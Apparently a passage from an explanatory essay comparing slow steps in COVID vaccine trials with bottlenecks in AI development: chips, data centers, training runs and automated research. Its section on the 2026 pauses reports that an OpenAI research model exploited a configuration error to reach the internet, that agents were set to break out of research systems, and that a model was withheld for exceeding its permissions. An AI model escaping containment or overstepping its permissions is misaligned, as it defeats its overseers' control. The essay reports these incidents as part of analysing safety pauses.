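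If a trial has 30,000 participants, split evenly between vaccine and placebo, and 1% of the placebo group falls ill within six months, that group will have 150 cases. A vaccine that prevents 60% of cases would leave 60 in the vaccine group, for a total of 210, or 35 a month. The trial would reach a target of 150 cases in about 4.3 months, and doubling enrollment would halve that time.

Doubling enrollment would not shorten the other waits. Pfizer gave its two doses 21 days apart and counted only cases that began at least seven days after the second dose, so immunity had time to form. The FDA also wanted two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. The table applies these rules to the example and assumes everyone receives the first dose on the same day.

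| Participants | Cases a month | Months until 150 cases, from first dose | Months until safety follow-up is complete | Earliest application (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 35 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 60,000 | 70 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 120,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The first doubling saves about two months. The second saves less than two weeks, because the safety follow-up is now on the critical path.

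### From July to December

The large Moderna and Pfizer trials both enrolled their first participants on July 27, 2020, according to Moderna's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P301* (2025) and *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people at 99 U.S. sites, finishing on October 22. Pfizer's trial ran in six countries, first enrolling about 30,000 people and later adding about 14,000.

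Pfizer planned its final analysis at 164 cases, with earlier looks at 62, 92 and 120, according to the FDA's (2020) briefing document for its outside advisers. Moderna's target was 151, with looks at 53 and 106. Companies must fix these looks in advance and meet a stricter standard at the early ones, because every extra look is another chance for a poor vaccine to seem good by luck.

By November 4 Pfizer had 94 cases, more than it needed for its second planned interim analysis. Ten days later it had 170, eight of them in the vaccine group, and efficacy was 95.0%. Healio's *COVID-19 vaccine developed by Moderna, NIH gets FDA review date* (2020) reported that Moderna had 95 cases at its first interim analysis, which used data up to November 7. By November 21 Moderna had 196, 11 of them in the vaccine group, and efficacy was 94.1%.

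The table divides the time from first participant to authorization into successive waits. Moderna gave its doses 28 days apart and counted cases starting 14 days after the second, so its first countable case could come two weeks later than Pfizer's.

| Wait | Pfizer (days) | Moderna (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Both doses and time for immunity to form | 28 | 42 |
| Infections, up to the first look | 72 | 61 |
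| Further safety follow-up | 10 | About 11 |
| Preparing the application | 6 | About 12 |
| FDA review | 21 | 18 |
| Total | 137 | 144 |

Moderna's safety data would have reached a median follow-up of eight weeks around November 18. This date is an estimate based on the seven-week median in its November 11 data, as quoted in Fox Business' *Moderna COVID-19 vaccine has 'favorable safety profile,' FDA documents show*.

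The safety follow-up had been running while infections accumulated. On November 14 the median participant in Pfizer's safety analysis group had just passed eight weeks of follow-up after the second dose, so that person received the second dose around September 19 and the first around August 29. Pfizer therefore took about 33 days to give half the group a first dose, then waited 21 days for the second dose and 56 for the follow-up, and more trial sites could have shortened only the 33 days.

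Enough infections could easily have taken longer to accumulate. In Pfizer's placebo group, 162 people fell ill in 2,222 person-years of observation, or about 3.6% in six months. At the 1% rate in the example, Pfizer would have reached 94 cases around the end of December and 170 in March.

The fall surge accounted for much of the difference. Reported US cases roughly quadrupled between mid-September and mid-November. Pfizer counted 94 cases in the 72 days before November 4 and 76 in the next ten. Moderna counted 95 in 61 days and then 101 in 14. The surge caused only part of these jumps, because more participants had completed both doses by November. Pfizer had also left some swabs untested in storage while it discussed with the FDA whether to drop an earlier interim analysis at 32 cases. Still, because of the surge, both companies had more than enough infections by mid-November.

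The FDA's review took about three weeks for each vaccine, as staff checked the companies' analyses and ran their own from the original data. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States, which suggests that a faster review could have saved a week or so. Pink Sheet's *Pandemic Logistics* reports that the FDA was already taking some shortcuts for Moderna, since its reviewers briefed the advisers before they had fully verified the company's later data.

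### The two-month rule

In guidance on emergency authorization published on October 6, the FDA asked that at least half the participants in a vaccine trial be followed for two months or more after their last dose. It also wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). The Trump administration had held up the guidance for weeks, mainly over the two-month rule, according to BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). The rule made authorization before the November election very unlikely.

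Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects plausibly linked to vaccines generally begin within six weeks. Two months of follow-up would also show whether protection faded almost at once. Ordinary approval generally requires at least six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency list. The FDA's Peter Marks said the agency had in mind conditions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, which attacks the nerves, and transverse myelitis, which inflames the spinal cord (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

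In September, a British participant in an AstraZeneca vaccine trial developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, and the company's US trial stopped for more than six weeks while investigators looked into it.

Pfizer's safety data showed nothing that would have blocked authorization, but the trial was too small to detect very rare side effects. If none of about 18,800 vaccinated people develops a condition, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,300. Doctors later linked the mRNA vaccines to heart inflammation, mostly in young men and usually within a week of the second dose. They discovered the link only after millions of people had been vaccinated, and following the trial participants for a few more months would probably not have revealed it.

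The follow-up rule added about ten days, counting from Pfizer's first look at its trial results. The delay might have been two or three weeks if Pfizer had looked as soon as it had enough cases. Dropping the rule would have let people use the existing doses sooner, but it would not have produced any more. Krause and Gruber thought a shorter follow-up could destroy the decision's scientific credibility. Nobody can test that claim, but it was a serious concern when the president was publicly pressing for speed.

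### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed replacing the wait for infections with a challenge trial. Researchers would vaccinate some young, healthy volunteers, give others a placebo and then deliberately expose both groups to the virus. The trial could use about a hundred people instead of tens of thousands, and researchers would learn within weeks of exposure whether the vaccine worked. Thousands more would receive the vaccine in a separate safety study.

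Critics replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that the long-term effects of infection were unknown. Protection in healthy 25-year-olds might not carry over to the elderly, who were most at risk. Researchers would also have to manufacture the virus under strict controls and find a dose that infected people without making them very ill.

Britain announced funding for a challenge trial in October 2020 and infected the first volunteer in March 2021, three months after it began vaccinating the public. Researchers gave a tiny dose of virus to 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29. Of the 34 included in the main analysis, 18 became infected. Most had mild or moderate symptoms, many lost some of their sense of smell, and none became seriously ill.

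These results support part of the original proposal. At the same infection rate, about 26 of 50 unvaccinated volunteers would be infected. With a vaccine as effective as Pfizer's, only one or two of 50 vaccinated volunteers would be, so a trial of 100 people could have shown quickly that it worked. But 18 infections in young adults provide little information about rare harms, and because none were severe, the trial could not have shown whether a vaccine prevented severe disease.

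The British challenge trial infected its first volunteer four to five months after it was funded. If it had started in April 2020 and moved as fast, researchers might have been ready to infect volunteers around the end of August and to report on a vaccine in October, a few weeks before the large trials did. But the safety follow-up would still have lasted until mid-November, so Pfizer could not have applied any sooner under the FDA's rule. A challenge trial would have been more useful as insurance against a fall with few infections.

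In a later challenge trial at Oxford, researchers gave people who had already had COVID-19 up to 10,000 times the British trial's dose and still could not cause a lasting infection. To test another vaccine this way, they would have needed a newer strain or volunteers with little immunity.

### Relying on antibodies

By July 2020, early trials had shown that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines produced antibodies that blocked the virus in the laboratory. Authorizing them on that evidence could have brought the decision several months earlier, but nobody knew what level of antibodies would protect people. The FDA insisted on at least one well-designed Phase 3 trial, and in December Fink still listed immune markers among the questions to study after authorization.

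Russia authorized its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after testing it in 76 people. It began mass vaccination only in December, about the same time as Britain and the United States, partly because it had few doses. An early American authorization would have faced the same shortage, because factories had not yet reached full production that fall.

Antibody levels proved to be a good guide to protection. In 2021 a team led from the Kirby Institute in Sydney compared seven vaccines and found that those producing more neutralizing antibodies generally protected better. An analysis of Moderna's trial estimated an efficacy of 78% for people with a low antibody level and 96% for those with a level a hundred times as high. Both studies depended on the large trials that would have been skipped if vaccines had been judged by antibody levels alone. The mRNA vaccine from CureVac, a German company,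 also had encouraging antibody results but proved only 48% effective in 2021, partly because of new variants.

Regulators could use antibody levels as a shortcut once they knew from the first trials what to look for. The FDA relied mainly on antibody comparisons when it authorized Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 5 to 11 in October 2021. Britain approved a vaccine from the French company Valneva in 2022 after comparing the antibody levels it produced with those produced by AstraZeneca's.

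### Larger trials or faster enrollment

Warp Speed's plan already included some of the advantage of larger trials. Perna told the Senate that the program had set each trial at 30,000 to 50,000 participants, several times as many as a trial of a very good vaccine would have needed in a bad outbreak. Warp Speed also used disease forecasts to choose sites. Running a trial where the infection rate is twice as high halves the wait for cases, as doubling enrollment does, but doesn't require more volunteers.

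Enrolling people late can even slow a trial. When Pfizer closed its data on November 14, only 43.9% of all vaccine recipients had more than eight weeks of follow-up, because many had joined recently. Pfizer still met the two-month follow-up rule because the FDA accepted an analysis of the roughly 37,600 people enrolled by October 9.

Faster enrollment would have helped more. If Pfizer had given half of that group their first dose in 16 days instead of 33, the safety follow-up would have been complete in late October, more than two weeks sooner. By then the trial would probably have had enough infections for its first look at the results, since more people would have been at risk during September and October. But adding sites required more trained staff, and several vaccine trials were competing for them. Enrolling quickly also made it harder to recruit a representative group. Moderna deliberately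 slowed its enrollment in September to recruit more Black and Hispanic volunteers, whose communities the pandemic had hit especially hard.

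## Chips, data centers and training runs as the slow steps in AI development, 2024–2026

Some steps in AI development are as hard to speed up as waiting for trial volunteers to fall ill. A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips or more adjust these weights over weeks or months. The model is trained first to predict text well and then to carry out tasks.

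Data centers, and the power stations and chip factories that supply them, correspond to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Training runs are more like flight tests, because some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. The closest counterpart to a vaccine trial is the time a developer spends checking that a new model is safe to use.

### Building data centers and finding power

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait for more chips. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI.)

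| What the developer does | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Rents up to a few thousand chips | Days |
| Buys tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Builds a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| Builds a data center of more than a gigawatt | 1–3 years |
| Builds a large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Has a chip factory expanded | About 2 years |
| Has a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

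Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. It used an empty factory in Memphis, so it didn't have to put up a building, which normally takes 18 to 24 months in the United States (Lovely 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). When Epoch AI tracks new sites by satellite, it allows about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, so xAI was only slightly faster than usual at the work it had to do.

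Getting power to a data center can take longer than building it. Lovely cites an industry estimate that the average American project waits four years for power. Yet the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Their developers can choose places with plenty of natural gas and few permit problems, and some install their own generators. Developers also build in phases, so the first chips can start running before the other halls are finished.

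Epoch AI expected every tenfold increase in a company's chips to add about a year to the wait, which would slow growth. There is little sign of a slowdown at the biggest sites yet, as the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the forecast was about a company's whole stock of chips rather than a single site, and the longest waits in the table apply to projects larger than any so far.

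### Why a training run takes months

Training proceeds in small updates. The chips run the current model on a batch of text, compare its predictions with the actual words, work out how each weight should change, and change them all. The next update has to start from the new weights, so the updates must run one after another. At 15 seconds each, 500,000 updates would take 87 days. A developer can split each batch among more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. A developer can also make the batch bigger, but beyond some size the extra text hardly improves the update.

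In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this property serial depth. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

Developers could make their models better by training them for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a run mostly uses the methods and chips available when it starts. A developer that waits can start with better ones. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g*, then for a fixed finishing date the useful size of a run of length *L* is proportional to

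*L* × e^(–*gL*),

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. That makes *g* = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length 8.6 months.

The longest training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027, give or take a year or two, and a frontier run ending in late 2026 would last a little over seven months. The true length is uncertain because companies seldom publish it. Developers can release new versions of a model more often than that because they can train an existing model further without starting again.

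Before a very large training run, engineers usually do smaller ones to find faults. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, call these "derisking runs" and suggest they partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. These runs serve the same purpose as the pilot plants that Groves skipped, and a developer that skips them risks finding a fault months into the main run.

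### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

When Groves added a route to the bomb, he paid for another plant. K-25 could only do gaseous diffusion, so it took no capacity from Y-12, although both plants needed builders and materials. An AI developer can use its chips for almost any method. Building a data center early is therefore much less risky, because the developer can switch the chips to another method within days if one fails. But until more chips arrive, every chip used for a second route has to be taken from the first route or from serving customers.

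The routes in the worked example at the start took 24 to 60 months, with every length equally likely, and all of them succeeded. One route took 42 months on average, and the faster of two took 36. Suppose two routes share the chips equally, and chips limit a share *f* of the time each route would take alone, spread evenly over the work. That part takes twice as long with half the chips, so the average wait for the faster route becomes 36 × (1 + *f*) months. This is shorter than the 42 months for a single route only if *f* is below one sixth.

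| Share of each route's time that chips limit | One route (months) | Two routes (months) | Three routes (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| 10% | 42 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| 16.7% | 42 | 42 | 44 |
| 30% | 42 | 46.8 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 42 | 54 | 66 |

At 10%, a third route adds nothing to the saving from the second. At 50%, running two routes together costs a year.

If routes can fail, sharing looks better, because a developer that backs one route may have to start over. Suppose each has a 50% chance of working, a bad route takes as long to fail as a good one takes to succeed, and the chips from a failed route go straight to the other. Trying two routes one after the other, each with all the chips, takes 56 months on average when at least one works. Running them together takes 40 + 36*f* months, which is less than 56 if *f* is below four ninths, or about 44%. More generally, if each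 route works with probability *p*, independently of the other, sharing saves time when

*f* < (7 – 6*p*)/(12 – 6*p*).

With *p* = 1 this gives one sixth again. Even when success is very unlikely, the limit never rises above 58%. If chips delay most of the work, trying two routes one after the other is faster than trying both at once.

A company's stock of chips can grow a lot over several years. OpenAI's was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would be 16 times as large after 42 months. But the technical routes would still have to share whatever chips the company had at the time.

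Nobody has published a good estimate of *f*. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies discussed what would happen if AI systems took over their work. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already queuing for chips. The wait for chips counts toward *f* because more chips would shorten it, but the serial part of a run does not, because it takes just as long whether or not another route is using chips.

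The researchers also said that small experiments mostly wait for someone to write the code. For these experiments *f* may be well under one sixth, so a developer can test many ideas at a small scale and then give most of its chips to the best one. This is close to Nelson's advice to run parallel projects while they are cheap. This approach works less well for methods that only show their value in a large model. Training with human feedback, for example, worked for GPT-3, but one researcher doubted it would have improved the much smaller GPT-2. The interviews date from March 2024, and if AI systems have sped up coding since then, chips now limit a larger share of the remaining time.

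### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times article *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had patched software and tightened network restrictions.

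In late September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay within its instructions and permissions as well as the company wanted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a longer delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, which is how well a model's behavior fits its developer's intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)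 reports that smaller research projects are continuing, that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, and that the run may start later still if the improvements are not ready.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause seems to be partial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that the company released updates to two of its leading models on November 9 and says the pause covers only some newer models. The post objects that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training begins. But it concedes that in October, when a false statement would have carried legal risk, Anthropic told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month.

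A second design for the next model would not have ended either training pause sooner. It would have trained in the same faulty research environment at OpenAI, and its weights would have needed the same protection at Anthropic. Parallel work on the security problems may have helped, since OpenAI had several teams of agents looking for vulnerabilities at once. A second design might also have helped when GPT-6.1 Astra was held back, because a differently trained model might have stayed within its permissions and been ready to release.

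Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance. Like the FDA's two months of follow-up for vaccines, the wait gives people time to notice problems. More researchers could examine the model more thoroughly, but they would not shorten the wait.

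Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he thinks six weeks is far too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an agreement with China. If he is right, safety work would take longer than building any data center or chip factory in the table.

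### Proposals for a national AI program

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most mental work as well as people. A year later President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research, and to try to show it working on at least one problem within 270 days. The mission aims to speed up science in general and does not pool private companies' chips for one large training run.

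Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a program that pooled computing resources could carry out. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output and Apollo 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025. Spending Apollo's share on chips and data centers for three years would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Berg and Ho also projected that AI chip sales to American companies would total the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁹. From these figures they estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be possible by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

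The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Berg and Ho think the government could supply that much power by giving the project first claim on gas plants already planned for 2027. They concede that trial runs at intermediate sizes would take time, and that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might cut off the chip supply when the government most wanted such a project.

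The end-of-2027 date assumed that spending would rise from 2025. The government has not taken charge of the companies' chips, but private spending has risen anyway. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks was 1.4% of US output in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. That increase is nearly as large a share of output as Apollo took at its peak, so a national program would now add less money than the original comparison suggests.

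The country could still combine its companies' chips in a single project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, about a year's growth at the recent rate of fourfold a year. But the companies now use their separate stocks of chips to try somewhat different methods, and a single project would have to choose among those methods or divide its chips between them. Pooling therefore makes most sense if the leading method is likely to work and mainly needs more chips. If nobody knows which method will work, the country could gain a year of computing growth but lose more than a year by backing the wrong method.

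## Whether large numbers of AI researchers would save calendar time, 2025–2026

A company that can't tell which method will work could try more of them if it had more researchers, and AI systems are starting to supply the labor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues, several of whom work at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

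The 26% figure measures how much of the work AI systems do, not how much sooner the results arrive. Most arguments about the time saved concern fully automated AI research, a later stage in which AI systems do everything from proposing ideas to running and judging experiments.

### The feedback argument

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes the best-known case for a large speedup. It concerns software, meaning algorithms, data, training methods and everything else in AI development except the chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress could speed up or slow down.

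In Forethought's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the next one takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half. The waits then shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though in reality software would reach some physical limit first. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the waits grow from two months to three and then to four and a half.

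Researchers use *r* for the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's guess for AI in general was about 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing, so progress in that case might or might not accelerate.

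A later forecast, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assumes that a company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person, giving it 900 times as much labor. It puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. These odds depend on how far software can improve, which is largely guesswork. The forecast also leaves out pauses to understand new systems or check their safety, although OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for such reasons in 2026.

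The five researchers Forethought interviewed guessed that the same 900-fold increase would make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average guess of about 5. These guesses may be too high, because Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and thought they were most representative of those who expect fairly quick progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

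### Three imagined companies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, approached the question by imagining a company with less labor than today's companies have. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which he wrote with Lifland, compares three companies that use the same total amount of chip time.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
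| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | None above today's median | Like a leading AI company's | All world-class |

The automated company fits 50 years of work into one calendar year because its AI staff think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieves. If losing that much labor slows progress tenfold, he argues, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold.

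One objection is that 200,000 researchers would duplicate one another's work and struggle to coordinate. Economists often model this parallel penalty by assuming that output grows as the number of researchers raised to a power below 1. Greenblatt allows for it by making the rise in staff much larger than the fall. The slow company has a fifth of the normal company's staff, while the automated company has 50 times as many. With a power of 0.7 for the fall and 0.3 for the rise, the two changes affect output by about the same factor (5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2).

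With a power of 0.4, 50 times the staff would produce

50^0.4 ≈ 4.8 times the output.

A year's work would then take two and a half months if all of it were labor. In the next table, the normal company instead spends part of its year waiting for experiments, and extra labor cannot shorten the waits.

| Share of the year spent waiting | Time with 50 times the staff (months) | Time with 50 times the staff, each 50 times as fast (months) |
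|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 6.0 |

On these assumptions, a 20-fold speedup is possible only if waiting takes less than 5% of the year. Greenblatt's estimate therefore depends on AI researchers finding ways to shorten the waits. They might choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale or stop them as soon as the result is clear. Some of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected large gains from this, but others thought companies already chose and scheduled their experiments well.

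Another objection is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips, so a severe shortage of labor would hurt them more than a surplus would help. Similarly, a farmer would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water, but would gain little from a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt replies that the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so there is no reason to treat today's balance as special. That is a fair reply, but researchers had 12 years to adapt their methods to that growth. The imagined slow company seems hopeless partly because it has to use methods designed for a much larger staff. If it had always been short of labor, it would have automated more of its work and would be closer to the normal company.

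### Can researchers replace chips?

Careful researchers may need fewer experiments than careless ones, but they still have to run some. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which companies increase their computing per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labor can make up for a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually limit progress, however many researchers there are.

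*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its two measures of what the chips provide give opposite answers.

An estimate using the raw amount of research computing put the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing at 2.58. The two looked like easy substitutes because companies had bought much more computing per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages.

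They then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs had grown so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share on computing, as one would expect if researchers can't do without large experiments. The estimated elasticity was –0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

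The second result rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much research computing each company used, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. In effect, they held the number of large experiments constant for a decade. The true ratio may be very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

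An elasticity below 1 still allows some speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula to find the limit. If labor and computing have equal weight and the elasticity is *s*, unlimited labor with a fixed stock of chips can multiply the speed of progress by at most

2^(*s*/(1 – *s*)).

The table applies the formula to the 900-fold increase in labor from the interviews.

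| Elasticity | Speed with 900 times the labor | Speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.8 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 17 times | About 1,000 times |
| 1.00 | 30 times | No limit |

The interviewees' guesses of 2 to 20 times fit almost any of these elasticities. If their average of 5 is right, the elasticity is about 0.7, close to one estimate for American manufacturing. In that case, adding still more researchers would achieve little.

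Forethought expects a higher elasticity in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1, for three reasons. First, the manufacturing studies measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Second, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given quality. Third, training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past decade, so researchers could run fewer experiments near the largest scale, yet progress did not slow. This also counts against Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant number of such experiments. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year.

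### A limit on useful parallel work

A parallel penalty of 0.4 sets no upper limit on how much output can grow as researchers are added. A million times as many researchers would produce about 250 times the output. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. He writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

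He proposes that at any moment a company can usefully divide, coordinate and recombine the work of only a limited number of researchers, and that any beyond that number add nothing. Better tools, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise the limit. But someone has to invent those tools, and only a limited number of people or AI systems can usefully work on that research too.

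Trammell considers three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it makes no difference, and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than AI technology itself, progress still accelerates without end, but takes longer to do so.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary steady growth, automation may make progress permanently faster, but the pace does not keep increasing.

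Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. He expects that at first AI researchers will be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and results immediately. A company might therefore get a large speedup early and reach the limit only later.

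### What the measurements show so far

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress had already become self-reinforcing. They measured AI ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past growth in research effort and efficiency, they took *r* to be about 1. They estimated that the score rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). On these estimates, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people.

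The estimate of the actual figure is based on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly 12-fold gain.

The fourfold figure comes from staff rating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. If so, an average over 16 points understates what the latest models add. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

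The conclusion is also sensitive to *r*. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%, so a 9% gain would be enough if *r* were 1.9. It seems safer to conclude that the feedback was probably not self-sustaining by mid-2026 than to rely on the gap between 9% and 15%.

AI systems can save time without crossing this threshold, but none of the productivity figures measures how much sooner projects finished. In a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That increase probably overstates their progress, because more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries.

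Direct comparisons between AI systems and human researchers have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own found better solutions to one problem in AI safety research than human experts did. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Which lessons carry over

RAND's rule of pursuing three or four routes at once suits full-size training runs, which are expensive. A small AI experiment is more like a trial in Scherer's drug search, where the best number of routes was 108. Large numbers of AI researchers should therefore help most with small experiments.

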